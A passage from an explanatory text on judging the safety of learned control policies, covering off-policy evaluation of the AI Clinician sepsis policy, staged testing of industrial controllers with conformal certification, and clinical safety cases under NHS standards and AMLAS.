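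They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's records into four-hour steps, giving up to 18 decisions per stay. Each step had 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, and a clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. From the Boston records, the researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to limit the policy to treatments doctors really used.

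The resulting policy was deterministic, so for the evaluation the researchers softened it to choose the recommended action 99% of the time and the other 24 actions 1% of the time in total. This gives every stay a weight above zero. But if the other actions share that 1% equally, and doctors were as likely to choose the recommended action as the one they took, a single mismatch still cuts a stay's weight by a factor of about 2,400. The estimate therefore depends mostly on stays in which the doctors' actions matched the policy's recommendations almost throughout.

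The researchers built 500 versions and selected the one with the best lower confidence bound. On the second database, weighted importance sampling gave it a value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. A value of 84.5 implies that no more than about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas the doctors used them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Imperial College London publicised the work under the title *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, though the researchers called for prospective trials in their paper.

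### Too few matching patients

Three members of the AI Clinician team helped write an early warning about such estimates, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018). It tested a similar sepsis policy on patients from the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight in the estimate. Their stays lasted 3.7 four-hour steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate gave little information about long and difficult cases. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

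With one weighted estimator, a policy of never giving either treatment scored best. Only untreated patients matched that policy, and they were less ill to begin with. Jeter and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* that the AI Clinician's score had the same flaw.

The AI Clinician's developers answered in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that their policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so its score can't come from a preference for untreated patients. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions had agreed with the policy. This is a good answer to the charge that the policy amounts to doing nothing, but it doesn't solve the shortage of matches. If doctors choose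 the recommended action 5% of the time, only about one stay in 8,000 will match the policy for three decisions in a row.

The lower mortality among patients with matching doses is weaker evidence than it looks. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality in the same way for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and both seemed to do well. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends low doses will produce this pattern. Agreement on vasopressors is also easy to achieve because most patients receive none, as *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes of a similar policy.

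### What the records leave out

Doctors also act on things they see or hear at the bedside but don't record. If these things also affect the outcome, they are hidden confounders, and the estimated effect of the treatment includes differences between patients that existed before it. Namkoong and colleagues show that even a little hidden confounding at every decision can badly bias the estimate, because the errors multiply. If each ratio in the weight is 10% too high, ten decisions make the weight 2.6 times what it should be.

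The same problem can distort the policy itself. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured options that doctors had rarely tried. The AI Clinician partly guarded against this by excluding rare transitions. Its developers also reported that their model of patients, run with the doctors' own policy, predicted 22.47% mortality against an actual 22.5%. But that only tests the model under the treatment it learned from. The simulator at the Darmstadt factory also matched the plant's totals, but relying on it led to the wrong choice of controller.

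Researchers can measure the error in a simulator, where they can run the policy and observe the results. Oberst and Sontag did this with simulated sepsis patients, hiding some of the variables from the algorithm. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reports that the weighted importance sampling and model-based estimates were both much higher than the policy's true reward.

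Confounding can also enter through the reward, even when the records contain the relevant variable. Rhee (2026) demonstrates this in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* with 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry. A learned policy for preventing blood clots appeared to outperform the doctors (p = 0.0002), and a standard check suggested that only very strong hidden confounding could explain the gain. But the reward was based mainly on disability three months later, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival, the gain shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291). The subtraction itself can remove about a quarter of a real effect, which is not enough to account for the drop.

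### Four-hour steps and other choices

Blood pressure can collapse in minutes, so Jeter and colleagues objected to the four-hour time steps and suggested faster feedback. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the steps were coarse and called them an initial compromise with the available data. They added that a feedback loop that only restores blood pressure would imitate existing practice without establishing how much fluid a patient needs to survive.

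Shorter steps have a drawback too, because they create more decisions on which the policy and the doctors can differ. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. The policies with one- and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall. But from a test set of roughly 2,750 stays, the effective sample size was about 48 when they trained and tested with one-hour steps, compared with 162 for four-hour steps. The policies' estimated values were mostly within a few points of the doctors' value of 94, so the ranking is not very secure.

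Frost and colleagues found a more serious problem with long steps. In real records of intensive-care patients on insulin, they looked at cases where a nurse or doctor measured glucose and then changed the dose. When both events fell in the same step, the processed data often put the dose change first, so the glucose reading that had prompted it looked like its result. The order was reversed in over 70% of these pairs.

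They then trained policies on data from 30 virtual diabetes patients, in a simulator that the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal tests of artificial pancreas algorithms. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from. Yet evaluation on the same processed data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Results in a real hospital may differ, since the simulator scheduled decisions at random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. But the experiment shows that an evaluation can miss an error if it uses the same faulty data as the training.

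Seemingly minor technical choices can change the treatment a policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and repeated the process with different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) found that a neural-network policy for sepsis was similarly sensitive to data preparation and modelling choices.

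The AI Clinician's developers ran a check of this kind. They estimated the doctors' policy in 500 different ways, and the AI's lower confidence bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of them. In the other third, the AI's advantage was unclear. Testing the chosen version on a second database guards against choosing one of the 500 that did well only by chance, but not against confounding, because doctors everywhere give sicker patients more treatment.

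In their reply, the developers describe the system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. They also reject Jeter's attempt to reproduce the results, because it used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, which left out the decision whether to start a drug at all. The objection is fair, but the shortage of matches and the hidden confounding would be problems even without Jeter's experiment.

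### Better estimates from the same records

Newer estimators use more of the data. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a second model to predict the total reward that would follow each state and treatment under the policy, so a patient's treatment needn't match the policy throughout the stay. Its estimates are also much lower than the value that a learning algorithm assigns to its own policy, which was 5 to 131 times as high in about 450 of Rhee's training runs. Doubly robust estimators combine such a model with importance weights, so that one can partly correct for errors in the other. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) extends this approach to records that show only a noisy substitute for the real treatment, such as the dose a doctor ordered instead of the dose a nurse gave.

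All of these methods still depend on what the records contain. Frost and colleagues' misleading predictions came from fitted Q-evaluation. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends reporting results from at least two kinds of estimator and treating a disagreement between them as a finding, but warns that they can agree because they share an assumption.

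A more candid approach is to report a range, using a sensitivity analysis. The researcher sets a limit on how strongly a hidden factor could affect the results, then calculates the best and worst values consistent with that limit. If the range is wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the estimate without more data. Namkoong and colleagues obtained usefully narrow ranges by assuming that the hidden factor affects only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival. That assumption is plausible if staff follow a standard protocol afterwards, but less so for sepsis doses that doctors reconsider every few hours.

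Records are most useful for ruling out weak policies. They can show that a policy recommends treatments for which there is little evidence, or that its advantage disappears when the reward changes slightly. Clinicians can also check the predicted courses of individual patients for implausible recoveries, as in *Trajectory Inspection* (2020). A policy that stays close to what doctors already do is easier to evaluate but has less room to improve on their decisions.

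### Running silently beside clinicians

The next step is a silent or shadow trial, in which the system receives live data and makes recommendations that nobody uses. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) places this step before a clinical trial. The paper also analyses the hazard of sudden changes in vasopressor dose.

A silent trial can reveal practical faults that are not visible in old records. For example, each laboratory result in the AI Clinician's data was labelled with the time staff took the sample, so the system sometimes had results that doctors were still waiting for. In a silent trial, it would not have those results yet. The hospital can also check whether data arrive in the right units, how often the system fails to produce a recommendation, and how often it disagrees with doctors treating current patients.

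But a silent trial can't show whether the advice works. If the doctor gives a different dose, nobody finds out what the recommended one would have done. Comparing patients whose doctors happened to agree with the system to patients whose doctors didn't would repeat the mistake of the matching-dose graph.

### Trials with patients

A randomised trial removes hidden confounding, which an analysis of past records can't do. Doctors receive the advice for a randomly chosen group of patients, so bedside impressions and unrecorded illnesses are about equally common in both groups. Every patient counts towards the result without weighting. The trial also measures whether doctors accept, modify, delay or ignore the advice. Jia and colleagues propose that the doctor write down a dose before seeing the recommendation, and then decide. This shows how often the advice changes a decision, and in which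 direction.

Few learned policies have been tested prospectively. Catling, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven decision support for individualised cardiovascular resuscitation in sepsis*, found 26 reinforcement-learning studies up to September 2021. Of these, 22 used the Boston database and only one included any prospective validation. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies that trained policies on past records, published between 2016 and 2026 and drawn from across healthcare. Three tested the policy in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and 45 relied on records alone.

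Part of the reason is that the trials would have to be large. Researchers testing insulin dosing can measure glucose many times a day, but those testing sepsis treatment have to count deaths. If a policy cut mortality from 16.4% to 14.4%, a trial would need about 5,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Zhao describes a cheaper design for phone apps that send health advice, the micro-randomised trial, which randomises each message instead of each person. Randomising a high-risk treatment this often would be unethical.

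Even a trial of that size can miss rare harms. If the policy gave a fatal dose to one patient in 5,000, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that nobody in the treated group would receive one.

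## How can an industrial controller be tested before it runs a plant?

Engineers can test a control policy on a simulated plant under conditions that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant or a hospital patient. They can overflow a simulated tank, freeze its gauge, slow its valve and double the draw-off as often as they like. They can watch how the policy responds instead of inferring its behaviour from records of other people's decisions. They can then connect it to the real plant in steps. This process catches many faults before anyone relies on the policy, but it can't easily show that failures are very rare, because simulated results are valid only where the simulator is accurate, and experience on the real plant accumulates only in real time.

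### From the simulator to the real valves

Engineers build the simulator from the plant's design, its operating records or both. They call it a digital twin if they keep it matched to one plant. Yokogawa (2022) describes the Yokkaichi simulator as generated from design information, whereas Control Global mentions plant data. The difference matters because design equations can cover conditions the plant has never been in, such as an overflow, if engineers include them. The predictions of a simulator fitted only to records are guesses outside the range in which operators kept the plant. If the controller also contains a model fitted to those records, it shares the simulator's errors, and the test won't expose them.

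*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) avoids this problem by replaying old production batches. At each step the controller reads the plant's recorded state and recommends an action, which the engineers compare with what the plant actually did. The next state also comes from the record, whatever the controller recommended, so replay can reveal strange recommendations but not errors that build up. For example, if a controller always opens a tank's inlet valve slightly too little, a replay shows a series of small disagreements with the operators, but on a real tank the level would keep falling.

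The next step is to connect the real control computer to a simulated plant, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. This reveals delays, wrong units, lost messages and failures to hand control back. In the tank from the first section, where the level can rise 2 centimetres a second, if the command to close the valve arrives five seconds late, the level can rise another 10 centimetres. CISA recommends starting with crude tests, which are quick to repeat, then moving to realistic equipment outside production, and only then testing on the production system. It adds that virtual controllers can speed this up where physical effects don't matter. Hardware-in-the-loop testing still uses a simulated process, so it won't reveal an error in the simulation's equations.

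When operators start carrying out the policy's advice, the policy is used with real sensors and real weather for the first time. Unlike in a silent trial, the advice affects the plant's next state when operators accept it. They will probably reject the worst recommendations, so those remain untested. Operators also act more slowly than a computer, so a policy that works well when they carry out its advice may still make the valves oscillate when it controls them directly.

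An industrial controller can be tested in limited closed-loop operation, in which it adjusts the plant directly while engineers restrict how far it can move each valve and staff stay ready to take over. CISA advises caution at this stage because problems can escalate before operators notice, and it tells owners to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. At Yokkaichi, the two companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. However, a controller kept within narrow limits gives little evidence about how it would behave outside them, so each time engineers widen the limits, they are in effect running a new test.

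### A chemical plant in software

To compare controllers, researchers need to test them on the same plant, but companies rarely share theirs. Many use the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel presented to chemical engineers in 1990 to give academics a problem with many of the difficulties found in industry. *Self-optimizing control of a large-scale plant* (Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues, 2001) describes its five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. It has 41 measurements, 12 valves and other settings to adjust, and 20 built-in disturbances, such as a change in the composition of a feed. The process is unstable without control, and an interlock shuts it down if the reactor's pressure gets too high.

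In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) shows how to build a useful test. Alhazmi fixed 13 scenarios in advance and ran each with three patterns of measurement noise. Five scenarios needed no intervention, so they would reveal a controller that intervened unnecessarily. In five others, basic control always ended in a shutdown but an expert-designed controller kept the plant running, which showed that a good controller could pass. The last three required a change of product grade.

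Alhazmi tested a general-purpose reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 5, which chose from a list of permitted actions while separate software checked each choice. The model kept the plant within its limits in all 39 runs, but a fixed table of rules, given the same information and checks, also avoided every shutdown. The model was better at diagnosis. It identified the cause in all 15 runs that would otherwise have ended in a shutdown, while the rules did so in only 2. Without the rule table for comparison, a reader might have concluded that the model's reasoning was needed to keep the plant running. The results are also weak evidence of how often the model would fail in practice, because Alhazmi chose the scenarios deliberately and real disturbances won't occur in the same proportions.

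### Searching for the point of failure

A fixed list of scenarios can also miss the conditions that a particular policy handles worst. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that searches for those conditions and then decides whether to approve the policy. They tried it on Tennessee Eastman and on a digital twin of a paper mill with 18 sensors and 3 actuators.

Each test condition x is a combination of stresses. For the paper mill these are sensor noise, delay and drift, and for Tennessee Eastman they are the built-in disturbances plus noise and sticking valves. The simulator runs the policy under x and computes a score:

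f(x) = 1 − (0.5·v + 0.3·c + 0.2·t/H)

Here v is the rate at which the policy breaks the limits, c measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, t is the recovery time, and H is the length of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. Jang and colleagues set the weights using knowledge of the processes, and changing them by 20% moved the rate of wrong approvals by about 1.2 percentage points.

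This definition of failure is fairly lenient. A policy with v = 0.1, c = 0.3 and t/H = 0.05 scores 0.85 and passes, although it breaks the limits a tenth of the time. The paper mill's limits are also limits on the product, requiring the paper's weight per area to stay within 2% of target and its moisture within 1.5%. Breaking them spoils paper but doesn't by itself endanger anyone, so "unsafe" in these results often means something closer to "performs badly".

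Testing every combination of stresses would waste most of the runs on conditions that the policy handles easily or has no chance of handling. Jang and colleagues therefore start with 50 runs and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score μ(x) under untried conditions and gives the uncertainty σ(x) of each prediction. The next condition to test is the one with the highest value of

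a(x) = −|μ(x) − 0.8| + β·σ(x) + γ·w(x)

The first term favours conditions where the predicted score is close to the pass mark, the second favours those where the model's predictions are uncertain, and w(x) favours those likely to occur in use. A condition with a predicted score of 0.81 and high uncertainty is worth a run, but one with a predicted score of 0.95 and low uncertainty hardly is. The model updates its predictions after each run. During the search, γ rises from 0.5 towards 2, which shifts the search from exploring widely to examining likely conditions. The search used about 152 runs per policy, compared with 185 for the most similar existing search method and 320 for an approach based on an ensemble of neural networks.

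### Approve, reject or abstain

Because the search collects borderline cases, its failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the policy would fail in use. Jang and colleagues instead judge the policy against a "deployment contract", which specifies a distribution of operating conditions (70% normal and 30% stressed in their tests), the highest acceptable probability of failure ε (5%), a tolerance α for wrong approvals (10%), and a conventional controller to fall back on. A policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of new conditions drawn from this distribution.

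A small neural network, the certifier, reads a summary of the search and produces a risk estimate p̂ between 0 and 1. Since it can be wrong, Jang and colleagues add a safety margin using a conformal method, which sets the margin from errors on earlier cases. They take 500 other policies whose safety they have measured, and calculate each one's error:

s = max(0, y − p̂)

where y is 1 for an unsafe policy and 0 for a safe one. An unsafe policy with an estimate of 0.3 has an error of 0.7, and a safe policy always has an error of zero. The margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors. The decision is then:

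| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| p̂ + q ≤ 0.05 | Approve the policy |
| p̂ > 0.05 | Reject it |
| Anything else | Abstain and use the fallback controller |

If the new policy is like the 500, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 501, so the error exceeds q at most 10% of the time. An unsafe policy is approved only if p̂ is at most 0.05 − q, which makes its error at least 0.95 + q and therefore greater than q. The probability that a policy is both unsafe and approved is thus at most 10%.

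In the main comparison, 4.4% of the policies the procedure approved were unsafe, averaged over the two processes, against 8.6% for the best alternative. The procedure reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies (its coverage), compared with 79.8% for that alternative. Its rate of wrong approvals was 3.7% on the paper mill and 5.1% on Tennessee Eastman. In a second comparison, with the methods adjusted to the same coverage of 85%, the rate was 4.8%, and the similar search method came closer, with 7.2%. The option to abstain contributed most, since wrong approvals rose to 16.4% without it.

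Abstaining doesn't remove the risk. By the same measure, the failure rate was 22.3% for PID and 11.2% for a cautious form of model predictive control, both higher than for the approved learned policies. The fallback in these tests was an even more cautious version of model predictive control.

### What the 10% means

The guarantee limits the probability that a policy is both approved and unsafe. A plant owner wants to know how likely an approved policy is to be unsafe, and that probability can be higher. If 1,000 policies go through the procedure, the bound allows an average of 100 wrong approvals. If the procedure approves 800 policies, up to 12.5% of those may be unsafe, and if it approves only 200, up to half may be.

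Jang and colleagues bound a quantity that Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the marginal deployment risk. Bai and Jin call the average risk among approved cases the selective deployment risk, and consider it the right measure when only low-risk cases should go ahead, which better describes a chemical plant. The 4.4% measures selective risk, so the experiments are more relevant to a plant owner than the theorem is. The coverage figure can't be used to convert between the two risks, because it counts rejections as well as approvals.

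The bound can hold even when the certifier is useless. A certifier could, for example, give every policy an estimate of zero. If no more than 49 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, at least 451 of its errors are zero, so the margin is also zero and the certifier approves every policy. The guarantee still holds because few of the policies are unsafe.

The guarantee also depends on how well the contract describes real conditions. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, wrong approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and at 30% they reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, but someone first has to notice that conditions have changed. The test runs are also short, at 8 hours for the paper mill and 48 for Tennessee Eastman, so wear that takes months will appear only if engineers build it into the test conditions.

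The new policy must also resemble the 500 used for calibration, which came from 18 combinations of training settings with about 28 random starts each. But a team is likely to train many policies and submit the one that looks best. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that this favours policies whose risk has been underestimated. For example, a policy that fails 8% of the time has an 18% chance of failing no more than 5 times in 100 tests, which would make it appear to meet a 5% limit. If a team tests 20 such policies, there is a 98% chance that at least one will appear to meet the limit.

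*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) proves that selected cases remain comparable if the selection rule treats calibration and new cases alike. A team that keeps the best of 20 policies could meet this condition by also choosing each calibration policy as the best of 20, but it would have to train 10,000 policies to get 500 for calibration. Prinster and colleagues offer a less demanding approach for cases where a safe policy already exists. They use data from the safe policy to calculate how far a new one may depart from it, starting with cautious versions before considering bolder ones. They tested this on tasks including medical questions and the design of biological molecules, but not on industrial plants.

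All of Jang and colleagues' results come from simulators. They compared the paper-mill twin with production data it had not been fitted to, including how the process responds to a sudden change in a setting. This is a better check than the Darmstadt researchers' comparison of energy totals. But a twin can respond correctly to ordinary changes and still be wrong near the point of failure, where plants have little data. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is relative to the simulator and recommend running an approved policy in shadow mode before it takes control.

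### Counting hours without trouble

Once a policy controls the real plant, its operating record becomes evidence that doesn't depend on a simulator. Suppose the policy has the same probability p of failing in every hour, independently of all other hours. The probability of n hours without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

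and for small p the solution is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour.

The 35-day test at Yokkaichi ran for 840 hours without trouble, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/840, or one failure in 280 hours. The test therefore can't rule out a policy that fails every 12 days on average. Four trouble-free years, about 35,000 hours, lower the bound to roughly one failure in 12,000 hours, or one every 16 months. The true rate may be far lower in both cases.

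These figures assume that the system stayed the same throughout. But engineers revised the Yokkaichi policy at least once, so perhaps no single version ran for the full four years. If one of the plant's fixed limits blocked a bad action, the hour still counted as trouble-free, so the bound applies to the whole setup, including those limits, rather than to the policy alone.

Somebody also has to notice and count the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, written for drug trials, advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The claim of four years at Yokkaichi without problems related to the model leaves out any problem that staff wrongly blamed on something else.

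The assumption of independent hours with equal risk is the hardest to defend. The 35-day test ran in January and February, so if the policy fails only in heatwaves, the 840 hours could not have revealed the problem. The following year of operation is better evidence because it was longer and temperatures varied by 40 °C. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out what an assessor can conclude when successive runs of a program may be related. In some scenarios, a record without failures justifies less confidence than one with a few, for instance if the perfect record suggests that the system has met only one easy set of conditions. Salako and Zhao also find that assessors need a certain amount of confidence before operational testing begins, or even good results will eventually reduce it. This is a good reason to do the simulator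 and hardware tests first.

A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the team would need 1,330 hours instead of 840 to support the same claim of one failure in 280 hours. This method soon becomes impractical for ruling out rarer failures. A plant would have to run for 34 years without a failure to support a rate of one in 100,000 hours, which is still lax for a safety function that operates continuously. Ten plants could collect those hours in under four years, but only if the same policy suited all ten.

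## What goes into a clinical safety case for a learned system?

Simulations, hardware tests and trouble-free hours each support only part of the claim that a learned controller is safe. A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The aviation, rail and nuclear industries wrote safety cases long before hospitals did, and in England they are now expected for most software used in patient care. People writing a safety case must state which dangers they considered and what they did about each one. But even after a careful analysis, a learned system can still recommend doses that its own developers call unsafe, as work on the AI Clinician shows.

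### The parts of a safety case

For the tank in the first section, the claim might be that the risk of an overflow is acceptably low as long as the draw-off stays between 10 and 25 litres a second. The argument for this claim could have two steps: the learned controller seldom lets the level reach 3.6 metres, and if it does, the float switch closes the inlet valve in time. Each step needs evidence. Simulator results and operating hours can support the first. For the second, engineers can calculate that the level rises at most another 20 centimetres while the valve closes, so it stays at or below 3.8 metres, and the rim is at 4 metres. Maintenance records also have to show that the switch works.

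The context is the set of conditions in which the argument holds, such as the range of draw-off and the valve's closing time. If wear increases the closing time from 20 seconds to 40, the level can rise 40 centimetres after the switch trips and reach the rim. The argument then fails, even though nobody has changed the controller or the switch.

The hazard log is a running list of hazards. For each one, it gives the causes, the possible harm, how likely and severe that harm is, the measures that reduce the risk, and the person responsible for them. The entry for an overflow would list a frozen gauge as a cause and the float switch as a measure.

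Residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures. Suppose the level reaches 3.6 metres once a year and the switch fails one time in 100. The tank will then overflow about once a century, and someone with the authority must decide whether that is acceptable. This estimate depends on an accurate failure rate for the switch. At Buncefield the high-level switch was already inoperable when the gauge froze, so it was certain to fail that night.

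### One case from the maker, another from the hospital

England has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes a product, and DCB0160 applies to each organisation that deploys it. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the maker can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but every hospital has to assess its own use of the product. For example, the maker of a dosing adviser can test whether the recommended doses are sensible, but only the hospital knows how quickly its laboratory returns results, which infusion pumps it uses and who covers the ward at night.

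A clinical safety officer reviews the risks, makes sure they are managed before the system goes live, and signs it off as safe to use. The officer must be a registered health or care professional with training in digital safety. According to Oskrochi and colleagues, that training typically takes only 9 to 12 hours, much of it online.

The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than having to comply. Since July 2025 the law has allowed standards that organisations must comply with, and since February 2026 these can also bind IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers only for future revisions. The review of the two standards began in December 2024, according to Digital Health's *NHS England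 launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). NHS England ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026.

### From a hazard to a requirement on a network

Neither standard was written for machine learning. A method from the University of York helps fill the gap by dividing the work into six stages (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). Each stage ends with a template for one part of the safety argument, which the developers complete with their own evidence. The method applies to factories and cars as well as hospitals. A system that advises on blood-pressure treatment is a convenient example.

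The first stage, scoping, determines how much the whole system's safety depends on the learned component. If the hazard is untreated, dangerously low blood pressure, the component might have to avoid recommending that such patients go untreated. An independent alarm or a doctor's review can make the component's safety requirements less strict. Developers must also allow for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily.

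The second stage turns this into a testable requirement, for example that the system recommends no treatment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases where average blood pressure is below 55 millimetres of mercury. In a driving example from Hawkins and colleagues, "identify pedestrians" becomes a limit on how much larger the box drawn around a pedestrian may be than the pedestrian. Clinicians need to take part because an engineer may not know which errors matter. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) warns that high overall accuracy can hide poor performance on rare conditions.

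The third stage covers data. Developers specify what the records must contain, divide them into sets for training and testing, and check that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For this adviser, the records must cover enough patients with very low blood pressure, however many patients there are in total. In the fourth stage, the developers train and test the model and explain their design choices.

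The fifth stage, verification, tests the model against each requirement using data kept out of training. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 independent cases without an error to support the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the model fails, the developers go back to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more data or reconsider the requirement. The sixth stage connects the model to the rest of the system and tests the combination in realistic situations. NHS Digital adds that the maker and the hospital should agree who will monitor the model, who will approve changes to it, and what staff will use if it fails.

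AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, so if the hospital's analysis misses a hazard, the six stages may not reveal it. Hawkins and colleagues designed it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A policy is harder to assess because its actions change the situations it faces next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the six stages to this problem and tries them on a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, running out of energy or spending too long in unsafe zones.

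### Four hazards in the AI Clinician

Before that adaptation appeared, a team from Imperial College London and York had applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Yan Jia, a safety researcher at York, pointed out that the system could be hazardous because it had no fixed rules to stop it recommending obviously dangerous doses. Festor, Jia and colleagues therefore used the medical literature and the judgement of expert clinicians to define four hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). Each hazard paired a possible patient condition with a dose that would be unsafe in that condition.

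They then counted how often doctors made these choices in 984,269 data points from the Boston intensive care records. Blood pressure here means mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazard | Patient's condition (pressures in mm Hg) | Unsafe choice | Data points in this condition | Unsafe choices by doctors |
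|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Blood pressure driven too high | Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood volume left untreated | Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
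| Fluid overload | Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Doctors made an unsafe choice at 21,489 data points, or 2.2% of the total, and the original AI Clinician did so at 20,079. The AI Clinician did better than the doctors on three of the four hazards, and the difference for untreated low blood volume was not statistically significant. The tests treat every data point as independent, but many come from the same patient, so the real uncertainty is larger than the p-values suggest. The total for doctors is also slightly doubtful, because the four counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more. Some choices may count under two hazards, or one of the figures may be wrong.

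The reward had depended only on survival. Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points, a figure they found by trial and error, for each unsafe choice in the records and trained the policy again. The new version recommended more low-dose vasopressor and made 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the doctors.

A penalty discourages a choice without forbidding it. If survival still scores +100 and death −100, as in the original system, the two outcomes are 200 points apart, so a penalty of 30 offsets a gain of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. The policy will still make an unsafe choice if it estimates, rightly or wrongly, that the choice improves survival by more than that. The original system also grouped patients into 750 states and gave every patient in a state the same recommendation. If the new version did the same, a penalty that applied to only some patients in a state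 may have been averaged out too much to change the recommendation.

Festor and colleagues conclude that the policy became safer with little loss of performance. Using off-policy evaluation, they estimated its value at 90, down from 99.5 before retraining, and the doctors' at 0. Some drop was to be expected because the new reward includes penalties. On the original scale, however, a value of 99.5 would mean that one patient in 400 died, and 0 that half did. The AI Clinician's developers had earlier reported an actual death rate of 22.5%. Unless the scale had changed, these values are not a credible guide to how many patients would survive.

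### What 16% and 0.881 mean

Safety engineers often draw the protections between a hazard and a patient as a row of barriers and estimate how many dangerous cases get past each one. Two figures from this study, 16% and 0.881, can be placed in such a diagram, but both are easy to misread.

The 16% comes from adding up the data points in the four conditions, which gives 158,028 out of 984,269. It is a share of moments in the records, so it doesn't mean that 16% of patients were ever in danger, and it doesn't mean that anyone chose an unsafe dose at those moments. Some data points may meet two conditions, so the true share could be as low as 15%.

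The 0.881 is the number of unsafe choices the retrained policy made divided by the number the doctors made (18,929 / 21,489), so the policy made 12% fewer. Calling 0.881 the integrity of the training barrier is misleading because it suggests that training stops 88% of unsafe choices. The 12% also overstates the effect of the penalties, because the original policy already made fewer unsafe choices than the doctors. Retraining reduced the original policy's unsafe choices by only 5.7%.

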